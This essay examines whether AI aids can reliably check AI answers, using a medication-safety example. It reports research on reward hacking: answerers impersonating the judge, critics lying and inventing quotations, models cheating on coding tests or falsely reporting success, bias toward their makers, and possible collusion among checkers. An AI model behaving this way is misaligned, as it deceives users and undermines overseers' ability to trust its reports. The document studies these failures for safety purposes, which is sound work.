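The large increases in false acceptance that Wen and colleagues reported are now weak evidence. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll reviewed the code and found major bugs that made the training unrealistic and especially prone to reward hacking. When they corrected one of the experiments, they found no support for the original claims. They did not redo the others, so their critique doesn't show that the effect is absent. In a post with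 the same title, they add that they don't dispute the general claim that training on human feedback creates an incentive to mislead.

Newer experiments with AI judges show the problem more clearly. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a model on competition-style maths problems using reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF), in which an AI judge supplies the reward. The judge was a weaker model that stayed the same throughout. The researchers used the right answers only to measure the results.

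When the answerer trained against the judge alone, the judge's approval kept rising while the share of correct answers peaked at 72.6% and then fell. The answerer learned to use authoritative language, to declare problems flawed and to insert comments that impersonated the judge. Less than a third of the way through training, this impersonation appeared about 90% of the time. The judge's reviews shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial.

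The researchers then added a critic, played by the same model. If six of the judge's eight votes favoured the answerer, the answerer received a reward of 0.75 and the critic 0.25. With the critic, the judge stayed reliable for much longer. Right answers peaked at 74.7% and remained near that level. Training on correct answers reached 77.3%, so the critic closed about 45% of the gap between training on the judge's verdicts alone and training on correct answers.

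A gain of two percentage points is small, but accuracy didn't collapse. That matters more, because developers have no answer key for most real tasks and so can't tell when to stop training.

In preliminary tests, a critic that stayed fixed while the answerer trained worked no better than no critic. This suggests that an aid has to adapt along with the answerer. But Kenton, Janzer and colleagues also cite work by Gould and others in which adding a critic raised accuracy while optimising the critic added little. It is still unclear whether the critic has to improve or only has to be present.

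The answerer also learned to fool the judge sooner when the researchers weakened the judge by stopping it from reasoning step by step and limiting it to fewer than fifty words. Letting the answerer reply to the critic nearly made up for the weaker judge in the share of right answers.

### Why a trained critic may be a poor aid

This kind of debate happens during training, and the user never sees it. In a blog post of the same title, Brown-Cohen and Kenton therefore accept that the critic may lie, as long as its attacks push the answerer towards correct solutions.

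Such a critic might mislead a user who consulted it directly. It received a higher reward whenever the judge rejected a solution, even if the solution was right. Early in training it often admitted that a solution was correct, but later it rarely did, even when it was instructed to confirm correct work. With the weakened judge, it invented quotations from the answerer's solution. If a critic like this told the woman that her assistant was wrong, she would learn little, because it would probably have objected to a correct answer too.

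The critic also learned to hack the judge by writing much longer critiques, which the judge favoured. Without a word limit, it won almost every debate. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues therefore capped critiques at 50 to 150 words, depending on the experiment. They think debate training will probably lead to hacking the judge unless developers restrict the debaters. A drawback of the cap is that some real mistakes take more than 150 words to explain.

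They compare their results with those of Wells and others, whose debaters also learned to exploit a weaker judge. In that study, the critic came to attack every solution in harsh language, and the judge rejected more and more correct solutions. In longer debates, the critic sometimes agreed with a solution at first and then denounced it in the final turn, when the answerer could no longer reply. A stronger judge also came to reject more correct solutions, but more slowly.

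A critic can be trained to be truthful, but it may still fail to convince the user of a mistake it detects. In another experiment, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues rewarded the critic for correctly judging whether a solution was right, and it learned to do this fairly well. When they rewarded it for leading the judge to the right verdict, it improved only slowly. They suggest that the judge may have been too hard to persuade or too inconsistent for the critic to learn from.

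The ability to persuade a judge may also carry over to new questions more easily than the ability to solve them. When the researchers trained on only a fifth of the problems, the model that learned from correct answers did noticeably worse on new problems. The model that learned from the judge's approval lost less of its ability to win that approval. This is probably because a judge's weaknesses are much the same on every question, while each kind of maths problem requires different skills. If so, an answerer could learn to exploit a type of aid from relatively few examples.

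Brown-Cohen and Kenton suspect that strong enough training against any fixed judge, however intelligent, will find flaws in it unless something in the training prevents this. Their experiments cover only maths, and the judge and the answerer were closely related models, so the results may not carry over to people judging much more capable systems. The hypothesis still gives users a reason to avoid an aid that resembles the judge used to train the answerer, though they will rarely know which judge that was.

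### Where the remaining errors gather

Training against a check can weaken the check even if the answerer learns no tricks. *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) argues this about AI agents that do safety research for people to review. Reviewers mark down the mistakes they notice and training removes those, so the mistakes that remain are concentrated among the ones reviewers are least likely to catch.

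Suppose an answerer makes 100 mistakes. Reviewers catch 90% of the 80 obvious ones and 20% of the 20 subtle ones, so they miss 24. Training then removes the kinds of mistake they caught, and the next batch contains only 24 mistakes, 8 obvious and 16 subtle. Reviewers who are as good as before will miss about 14 of these. Fewer mistakes get through, but the false acceptance rate has risen from 24% to 57%.

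An aid helps most if it catches mistakes that reviewers missed during training. An aid that developers have already used in training has lost much of its value, because the answerer now makes fewer of the mistakes the aid can detect. An aid that no developer has trained against is therefore worth more than its general ability suggests, until developers start using it in training.

Bowkis and colleagues give other reasons why AI mistakes may be hard to spot. Some mistakes don't resemble human ones. For example, an agent that designs a test for hidden scheming might name the file "scheming_test.py", which would reveal the test's purpose to the model taking it, and few reviewers would think to look for that. Agents also produce so much work that reviewers may have to hurry.

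The argument is mostly a prediction, and Bowkis and colleagues don't measure how far errors have already shifted towards reviewers' blind spots. They cite developers' own tests on impossible coding tasks, in which Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat 45% of the time and GPT-5.5 falsely reported success 29% of the time. But Bowkis and colleagues say many such errors are still relatively easy to catch.

Debate training partly aims to solve this problem by rewarding a critic for finding what the judge would miss. Bowkis and colleagues doubt it will be enough where the evidence calls for judgement. Splitting a hard question into parts helps only if people can judge the parts better than the whole. The parts may also depend on one another. For example, ten studies that rely on the same mistaken assumption can look like ten separate reasons to believe a conclusion.

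The woman's assistant may have learned from reviewers who checked that a guideline existed but not which medicines it covered. Training would then have taught it to stop inventing guidelines, but not to stop citing real ones that don't apply. An aid that only confirmed the guideline was real would miss the same mistake.

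## What the user must still take on trust

An aid that confirms that a guideline exists, but misses that it covers a different medicine, gives the woman no sign that it has failed. Her situation illustrates a general objection to checking AI with AI:

1. The user can't tell whether the answer is right.
2. So she can't tell whether an aid's judgement of the answer is right.
3. If she accepts the answer because the aid endorsed it, she is trusting the aid.
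4. If she asks another aid to check the first, she has to trust that one instead.

If all this is correct, AI help never reduces how much a user takes on trust and only changes which system she trusts.

### Where the objection breaks down

The user usually can't judge the whole answer, but she can often judge parts of it. For example, the woman knows no pharmacology, but she can see whether a guideline names her medicine.

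For the same reason, she can sometimes check an aid's output, such as a quotation from the leaflet, even when she can't check the answer. But the objection holds for verdicts given without reasons, critiques she can only take on trust, and any aid that reports no problem. Most aids therefore give her better grounds for rejecting an answer than for accepting one. The main exceptions are proof checkers and tests with a known chance of exposing a false claim.

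When the user accepts an answer because an aid found nothing wrong with it, she is trusting the aid. This is an improvement only if the aid deserves more trust than the answerer, which it often does.

Adding another aid doesn't remove the need for trust, but it can reduce mistakes if it catches some that the first one misses. The user can also finish by checking the medicine's leaflet or asking a pharmacist, rather than relying on an AI's verdict.

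### Reasons to trust an aid more than the answerer

Outsiders can inspect a simple aid, such as a short program that confirms a quotation appears on a page, and it has far fewer ways to fail than the assistant that supplied the quotation. It also helps if people other than the assistant's developers built the aid, from different data, and if neither they nor the aid gain anything when the user accepts the answer.

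An aid may also have been tested, which can give users stronger evidence about it than most have about the answerer. Suppose testers plant 300 errors in medical answers and the aid catches them all. An aid that missed 1% of such errors would have only about a 5% chance of doing this (0.99^300 ≈ 0.049).

But the result applies only to errors like the planted ones, and deliberate deception may look quite different. A tester who plants an error usually changes one detail of a correct answer, so the rest of the answer may contradict it. A system trying to mislead could make the rest of the answer fit the falsehood, or say only true things but leave out an important fact.

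The answerer could also choose errors that the aid misses. If there are 1,000 possible errors and the aid misses ten of them, an answerer that errs at random gets 1% of its errors past the aid, while one that knows those ten and makes only those errors gets all of them through.

Planted errors also test an aid's competence more than its honesty. A dishonest aid could report every planted error but not a real one, especially if it could recognise the test. Today's models may not be skilful enough to do this. In the simulations with science questions, the weaker checker accepted fewer of the answerer's deliberate errors than of its honest mistakes. A good record on planted errors is still useful, mainly as protection against ordinary mistakes.

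### How a novice can choose between experts

Philosophers have studied a human version of the problem. In *Experts*, Goldman (2001) asks how a novice can reasonably decide which of two disagreeing experts to believe without becoming an expert herself. The woman is in this position if one assistant says her medicines are safe to take together and another says they aren't. Goldman considers five kinds of evidence: the experts' arguments, agreement from other experts, ratings and credentials, their interests and biases, and their track records.

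Much of an expert's argument consists of what Goldman calls esoteric statements, whose truth the novice cannot know. She may still learn something from how the experts argue. If one expert has a rebuttal for every point and the other never does, the first probably knows more. Quick, smooth replies may also suggest knowledge, though Goldman warns that a skilled debater or a well-coached witness can give them without knowing the subject.

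These signs are much less reliable with AI. A model can nearly always produce a fluent rebuttal within seconds, and the critics trained against a judge learned to object to correct solutions as well as wrong ones. The woman would do better to look for statements she can check, such as claims about what the leaflet says.

A benchmark score or an outside audit is the closest thing an AI aid has to credentials. Goldman treats credentials as a form of agreement, because those who grant them confirm that the candidate shares their methods and accepts what they regard as basic facts. If another AI graded the test, the aid's score also reflects agreement, since part of it may come from mistakes the two models share.

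Goldman thinks track records may be the novice's best evidence. His example is a prediction of a solar eclipse in Santa Fe on 22 April 2130. Ordinary people can't assess it in advance, but anyone there on the day can check it by looking up. Similarly, someone who can't repair an air conditioner can see whether a repair worked.

An AI aid can build this kind of record by finding bugs that programmers then reproduce, or by making forecasts. A record for drug interactions is harder to observe. The woman might take both medicines and feel fine even if the combination harms one person in a hundred. Only an organisation that follows many patients could measure that, and she would have to trust its figures. A developer can also replace the model behind an aid, and the old record may then no longer apply.

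Goldman concludes that the novice's position is "a cause for neither elation nor gloom". *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem* casts more doubt on whether attempts to solve the problem can reliably lead a novice to a better justified judgement.

### Why agreement may add nothing

Goldman uses probability theory to show when a second expert's agreement counts. Let *H* be the claim that the two medicines are safe together, and suppose assistant X endorses it. The strength of this evidence is the ratio

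P(X endorses H, if H is true) / P(X endorses H, if H is false)

If assistant Y agrees, the woman should multiply that ratio by

P(Y agrees with X, if H is true) / P(Y agrees with X, if H is false)

When Y is as likely to agree with X's mistakes as with X's correct answers, the second ratio is 1 and Y's agreement is no evidence that X is right. This is true even if Y is as accurate as X. Goldman compares Y to a guru's follower, who believes whatever the guru believes and is therefore right just as often.

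Suppose the woman starts with no idea whether the combination is safe. X labels 90% of safe combinations and 20% of dangerous ones "safe", so the first ratio is 4.5. The table shows how much Y's agreement should raise her confidence.

| Second assistant | Agrees if the pair is safe | Agrees if the pair is dangerous | Chance the pair is safe |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 82% |
| Repeats X regardless of the truth | 95% | 95% | 82% |
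| Partly independent | 95% | 70% | 86% |
| Fully independent | 90% | 20% | 95% |

The error correlations measured between models suggest that most pairs are partly independent. Goldman describes two ways a second person's agreement can support a first person's claim. The second person may have reached the conclusion independently, as a second eyewitness might, or may have critically examined the first person's reasons and found them sound. An aid that consults different sources or tests the answerer's reasoning is therefore more useful than one that only returns the same verdict.

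In *When experts disagree*, Coady objects that Goldman's principle about non-independent opinions is not true in general and that the formal argument for it depends on an illegitimate assumption. The principle does seem to have exceptions. For instance, if many careful people chose to follow the same expert, their choice may be a sign that the expert is reliable. The woman can't usually infer reliability from agreement between two similar AI models, which may agree only because they learned from the same text.

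### Whether the systems could deceive her together

Besides making the same mistake by accident, an answerer and its checkers might cooperate to mislead the user. Drexler (2019), in *Reframing Superintelligence*, argues that designers can readily prevent such collusion, even among question-answering systems far more capable than people. The later essay *AI Safety Without Trusting AI* restates the argument, which rests on six pairs of opposite conditions.

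| Collusion is easier if | Collusion is harder if |
|---|---|
| there are few systems | there are many |
| it works even when some don't take part | a single defector can ruin it |
| the systems have similar histories and objectives | their histories differ and their objectives conflict |
| any two of them can communicate | information flows only through limited channels |
| they make repeated decisions and can observe the results | they make one-off decisions and observe little |
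| they all know these circumstances | they lack this knowledge |

Drexler points out that designers have ordinary reasons to prefer the conditions that make collusion harder. Competing systems produce better proposals, varied critics catch more mistakes, and a fixed model that treats each question afresh gives more stable results. A group of systems arranged this way could be trustworthy even if no individual system in it were.

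Suppose ten critics review a deceptive answer and each has a 20% chance of exposing it. The chance that all ten fail to expose it is about 11% if they act independently, but 80% if they are copies that always do the same thing. If each independent critic also objects to 5% of correct answers, about 40% of correct answers will draw at least one objection. A user who relies on a single critic to expose deception therefore needs a way to tell which objections are sound.

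The usual reply to Drexler is that systems much more capable than their designers might find a way to cooperate that the designers hadn't foreseen, if all of them would gain by it. They might not even need to communicate, if each could predict what the others would do. Drexler's defenders can answer that such systems would also predict that some of the others have opposing objectives and might expose them. Neither side has a proof, but Drexler needs only to show that some arrangements prevent collusion, which is much easier than showing that all of them do.

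Consulting two chat assistants is less safe than some other arrangements, because there are only two systems, they were probably trained on much of the same text, and the user may paste one's answer into the other. It helps if each sees her question only once and doesn't know that she will ask the other. A debate between two copies of one model is weaker still, since only the reward for winning separates them.

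Most of Drexler's conditions also do little about honest mistakes. Cutting off communication between two models doesn't help if both have already learned the same falsehood. Differences in how developers built the models help against both dangers, so a user or institution that can choose its aids should probably look for such differences first.

### Who supplies the aid

An expert's interests are often among the easier things for a novice to find out. Goldman cites a 1999 comparison of published cancer-drug studies, in which 38% of those with non-profit sponsors reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those sponsored by drug companies.

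A company that sells both the answerer and the aid has a similar conflict of interest, because an aid that often exposed the answerer's mistakes would make the main product look bad. An independent vendor has the opposite incentive, since frequent alarms make a checker seem useful. These incentives don't prove that either aid is biased. OpenAI's code reviewer, for example, does criticise code written by OpenAI's own programming agent, and a developer that wants to keep its customers has reason to catch mistakes before they do.

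Researchers have found that some models favour their makers. *Corporate Loyalty* (2026) examined how models respond to news stories about controversies at AI companies. xAI's models scored 0.15 on a scale from −1 (a model always favours other companies and never its own) to 1 (the reverse). In one test from *Value Leakage* (2026), a user mentioned a possible investment in an AI company and asked how likely the AI bubble was to burst within five years. Claude models gave answers more favourable to Anthropic, their developer, than to other companies. GPT models were neutral, and Gemini models were slightly biased against Google.

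The results suggest that a user who asks about an AI company, or about the safety of its product, should have the answer checked by a different supplier's AI. Neither result shows that a company built the bias in deliberately. The woman's question about medicines involves no conflict of interest, unless the supplier earns money from advertising medicines.

### Models judging their own output

An aid may also favour the answerer because they are the same model. Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, had twelve models judge whether programs passed tests whose results a computer could confirm. GPT-5 was right 97% of the time. But when code had failed a test, GPT-5 was about 20 times as likely to wrongly judge that it had passed if the code was its own as if an unrelated model had written it. Its few mistakes were therefore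 concentrated on its own failing code, where a user would most need a second look.

The effect was much smaller on a test of following instructions, where it was statistically significant for only two judges. A panel of five models from different families reduced the bias but did not remove it. Pombal and colleagues used such a panel as the standard for medical conversations, and by that standard GPT-5 rated its own performance about 4 points too high. Criteria about emergency referrals were more prone to this bias than criteria about accuracy, which is a concern for anyone who asks an assistant whether they need a doctor.

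A judge that seems to prefer its own wrong answers may be struggling with the questions rather than favouring itself. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, took questions that a judge had got wrong and replaced its answer with another model's wrong answer. The judge often favoured that answer too. On average, 89.6% of the apparent self-preference in earlier experiments came from the judge's difficulty with the question. Wrong answers get through in either case, but the remedies differ. Switching to another developer's model deals with favouritism, while a judge that finds the question too hard needs replacing with a more capable one.

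Telling the judge who wrote something can itself introduce bias. Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, had ten recent models rate sets of story ingredients that models had picked from a fixed list, so that writing style could not reveal the source. Without labels, self-preference disappeared after controls for quality and for how strict each judge was. But a set labelled as the judge's "own selection" scored about 0.4 points higher on a seven-point scale than one attributed to "another language model", regardless of which model had made it. Rating story ingredients is very different from checking facts, but a user loses nothing by leaving out where an answer came from and asking for the review in a new conversation.

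Switching to an unrelated model may not remove a preference for AI-written text in general. *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (Żatuchin, 2026) reanalysed an experiment in which five models chose between a human-written and a model-written description of the same item. Each of the five picked GPT-4's product descriptions over the human ones 77% to 95% of the time, while human judges did so 36% of the time. The models favoured their own text by a further 2 percentage points on average, which could be chance.

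The models in that experiment are old, and they were choosing between product descriptions, not judging what was true. If the same preference affects fact-checking, an aid from another developer might give too much weight to the first assistant's two fluent paragraphs and too little to a dry leaflet. Quoting the leaflet for the woman to read would limit the harm.

### Whether checking tools could make honesty pay

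So far the user has gained only from checks on her own answer. Forethought's *Design Sketches* (2025) argues that widely used checking tools could do more good by changing what people and companies choose to say. It proposes five:

- notes that add context to misleading content anywhere on the internet
- highlights on persuasive but misleading sentences
- public records of how reliable a person's or organisation's past statements have been
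- tests of AI systems for bias, flattery and manipulation
- a way to trace any claim back to its original evidence

The tests of AI systems would include "flip tests", which swap the company or ideology in an otherwise identical question to check for a consistent bias towards the model's creator.

Forethought contrasts two stable states that a society can settle into. In one, people expect honesty and investigate suspected lies, so honesty is usually the best policy. In the other, lying is so common that it costs little. If a misleading claim brings a gain *g*, and exposure has probability *q* and costs *L*, honesty pays when

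q × L > g

Checking tools raise *q*, and may raise *L* because more people hear about the exposure. Only a few users need to check. If a company makes the same false claim to 10,000 people and one in 1,000 checks it, about ten will find the mistake, and one of them may publish it, which would benefit the other 9,990 too.

This works less well for private conversations. An assistant's false statement about one woman's two medicines may reach only her, and if she doesn't check it, perhaps nobody will. The incentive also acts on the company, not directly on the model, so it helps only if the company can find the fault and train it away. A company that wants good ratings may train its model to pass the tests without making it more honest elsewhere. Forethought suggests varying the tests to make this harder.

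The proposals are designs supported by rough cost estimates rather than experiments. Annotating an hour's reading might take 3 million tokens (the short pieces of text that models process) and cost at least $1, perhaps far more. Writing a note once for something that thousands of people will read is much cheaper per person. Forethought expects adoption and trust to be bigger obstacles than the technology, because most people won't look for such tools and unreliable sources will have reason to discredit them or set up rivals. Building the tools into browsers and other platforms would partly solve the adoption problem, but users would then have to trust whoever runs the ratings.

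### Keeping people in the process

People can add protection even when they are less accurate than AI, if they make different mistakes. Suppose an AI aid misses 5% of wrong answers. A person who catches only 30% of wrong answers, including 30% of those the aid missed, cuts the share missed to 3.5%. A second AI that catches 95% of wrong answers but misses the same ones as the first leaves the share at 5%.

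*Toward Human AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* starts from this idea, but acknowledges that AI often outperforms simple human oversight. Its method adjusts people's and the AI's stated confidence to match how often each is right, then uses the adjusted confidence to decide whose answer to take on each item. Jain and colleagues had earlier tested the approach successfully with a combination that left uncertain sentences to people.

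In 2026 researchers left Google DeepMind to pursue this work at a new non-profit, Sampura Research. They expect people's role in checking AI to shrink, but think that for many years people will have strengths AI lacks. Their first aim is to build better judges by combining people and AI. If they are right, we would lose a useful safeguard by removing people as soon as AI becomes more accurate on average.

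The case is weaker if human mistakes are predictable. *Confirmation bias* warns that evaluators' biases can lead to systematic errors, and an answerer trained on people's approval has an incentive to exploit those errors. Even if people make different mistakes from an AI aid, they may still accept wrong answers that the answerer has learned to get past them. The woman's own judgement is therefore safest on narrow points she can settle by looking, such as whether a guideline names her medicine.

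She can ask a pharmacist about the rest, but this is an independent check only if the pharmacist doesn't get the answer from the same assistant. The table compares what she would have to trust in each case.

| Aid | What the user sees | What she can check herself | What she must trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second opinion | Another model's verdict | Whether the two verdicts agree | That the second model is right and doesn't share the answerer's mistake |
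| Critique | A specific flaw, or a report that there is none | The flaw, if judging it takes no expertise | That the critic left out nothing serious |
| Debate | Arguments for and against the answer | Any deciding fact that she can look up | That one debater knows the truth and can expose the other's errors |
| Source checker that shows passages | Quotations and where they come from | The wording, and whether it fits her case | The choice of passages and the sources themselves |
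| Source checker that gives a verdict | A statement that sources support the answer or don't | Very little, unless she finds the sources | The aid's reading of the sources, as well as their choice and accuracy |
| Random checks | The result of each small test | Each test she carries out | That the tests cover the whole claim and that any records are accurate |
| Proof checker | A formal statement and whether its proof passed | The statement, if she can read it | The checking software, and whoever explains the statement if she can't read it |
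| Reliability rating | A score for a model or supplier | The published method and some past cases | That the score is honest and applies to her question |
| Human expert | Advice, often with reasons | Qualifications, and reasons that need no expertise | The expert's knowledge, care and independence from the answerer |
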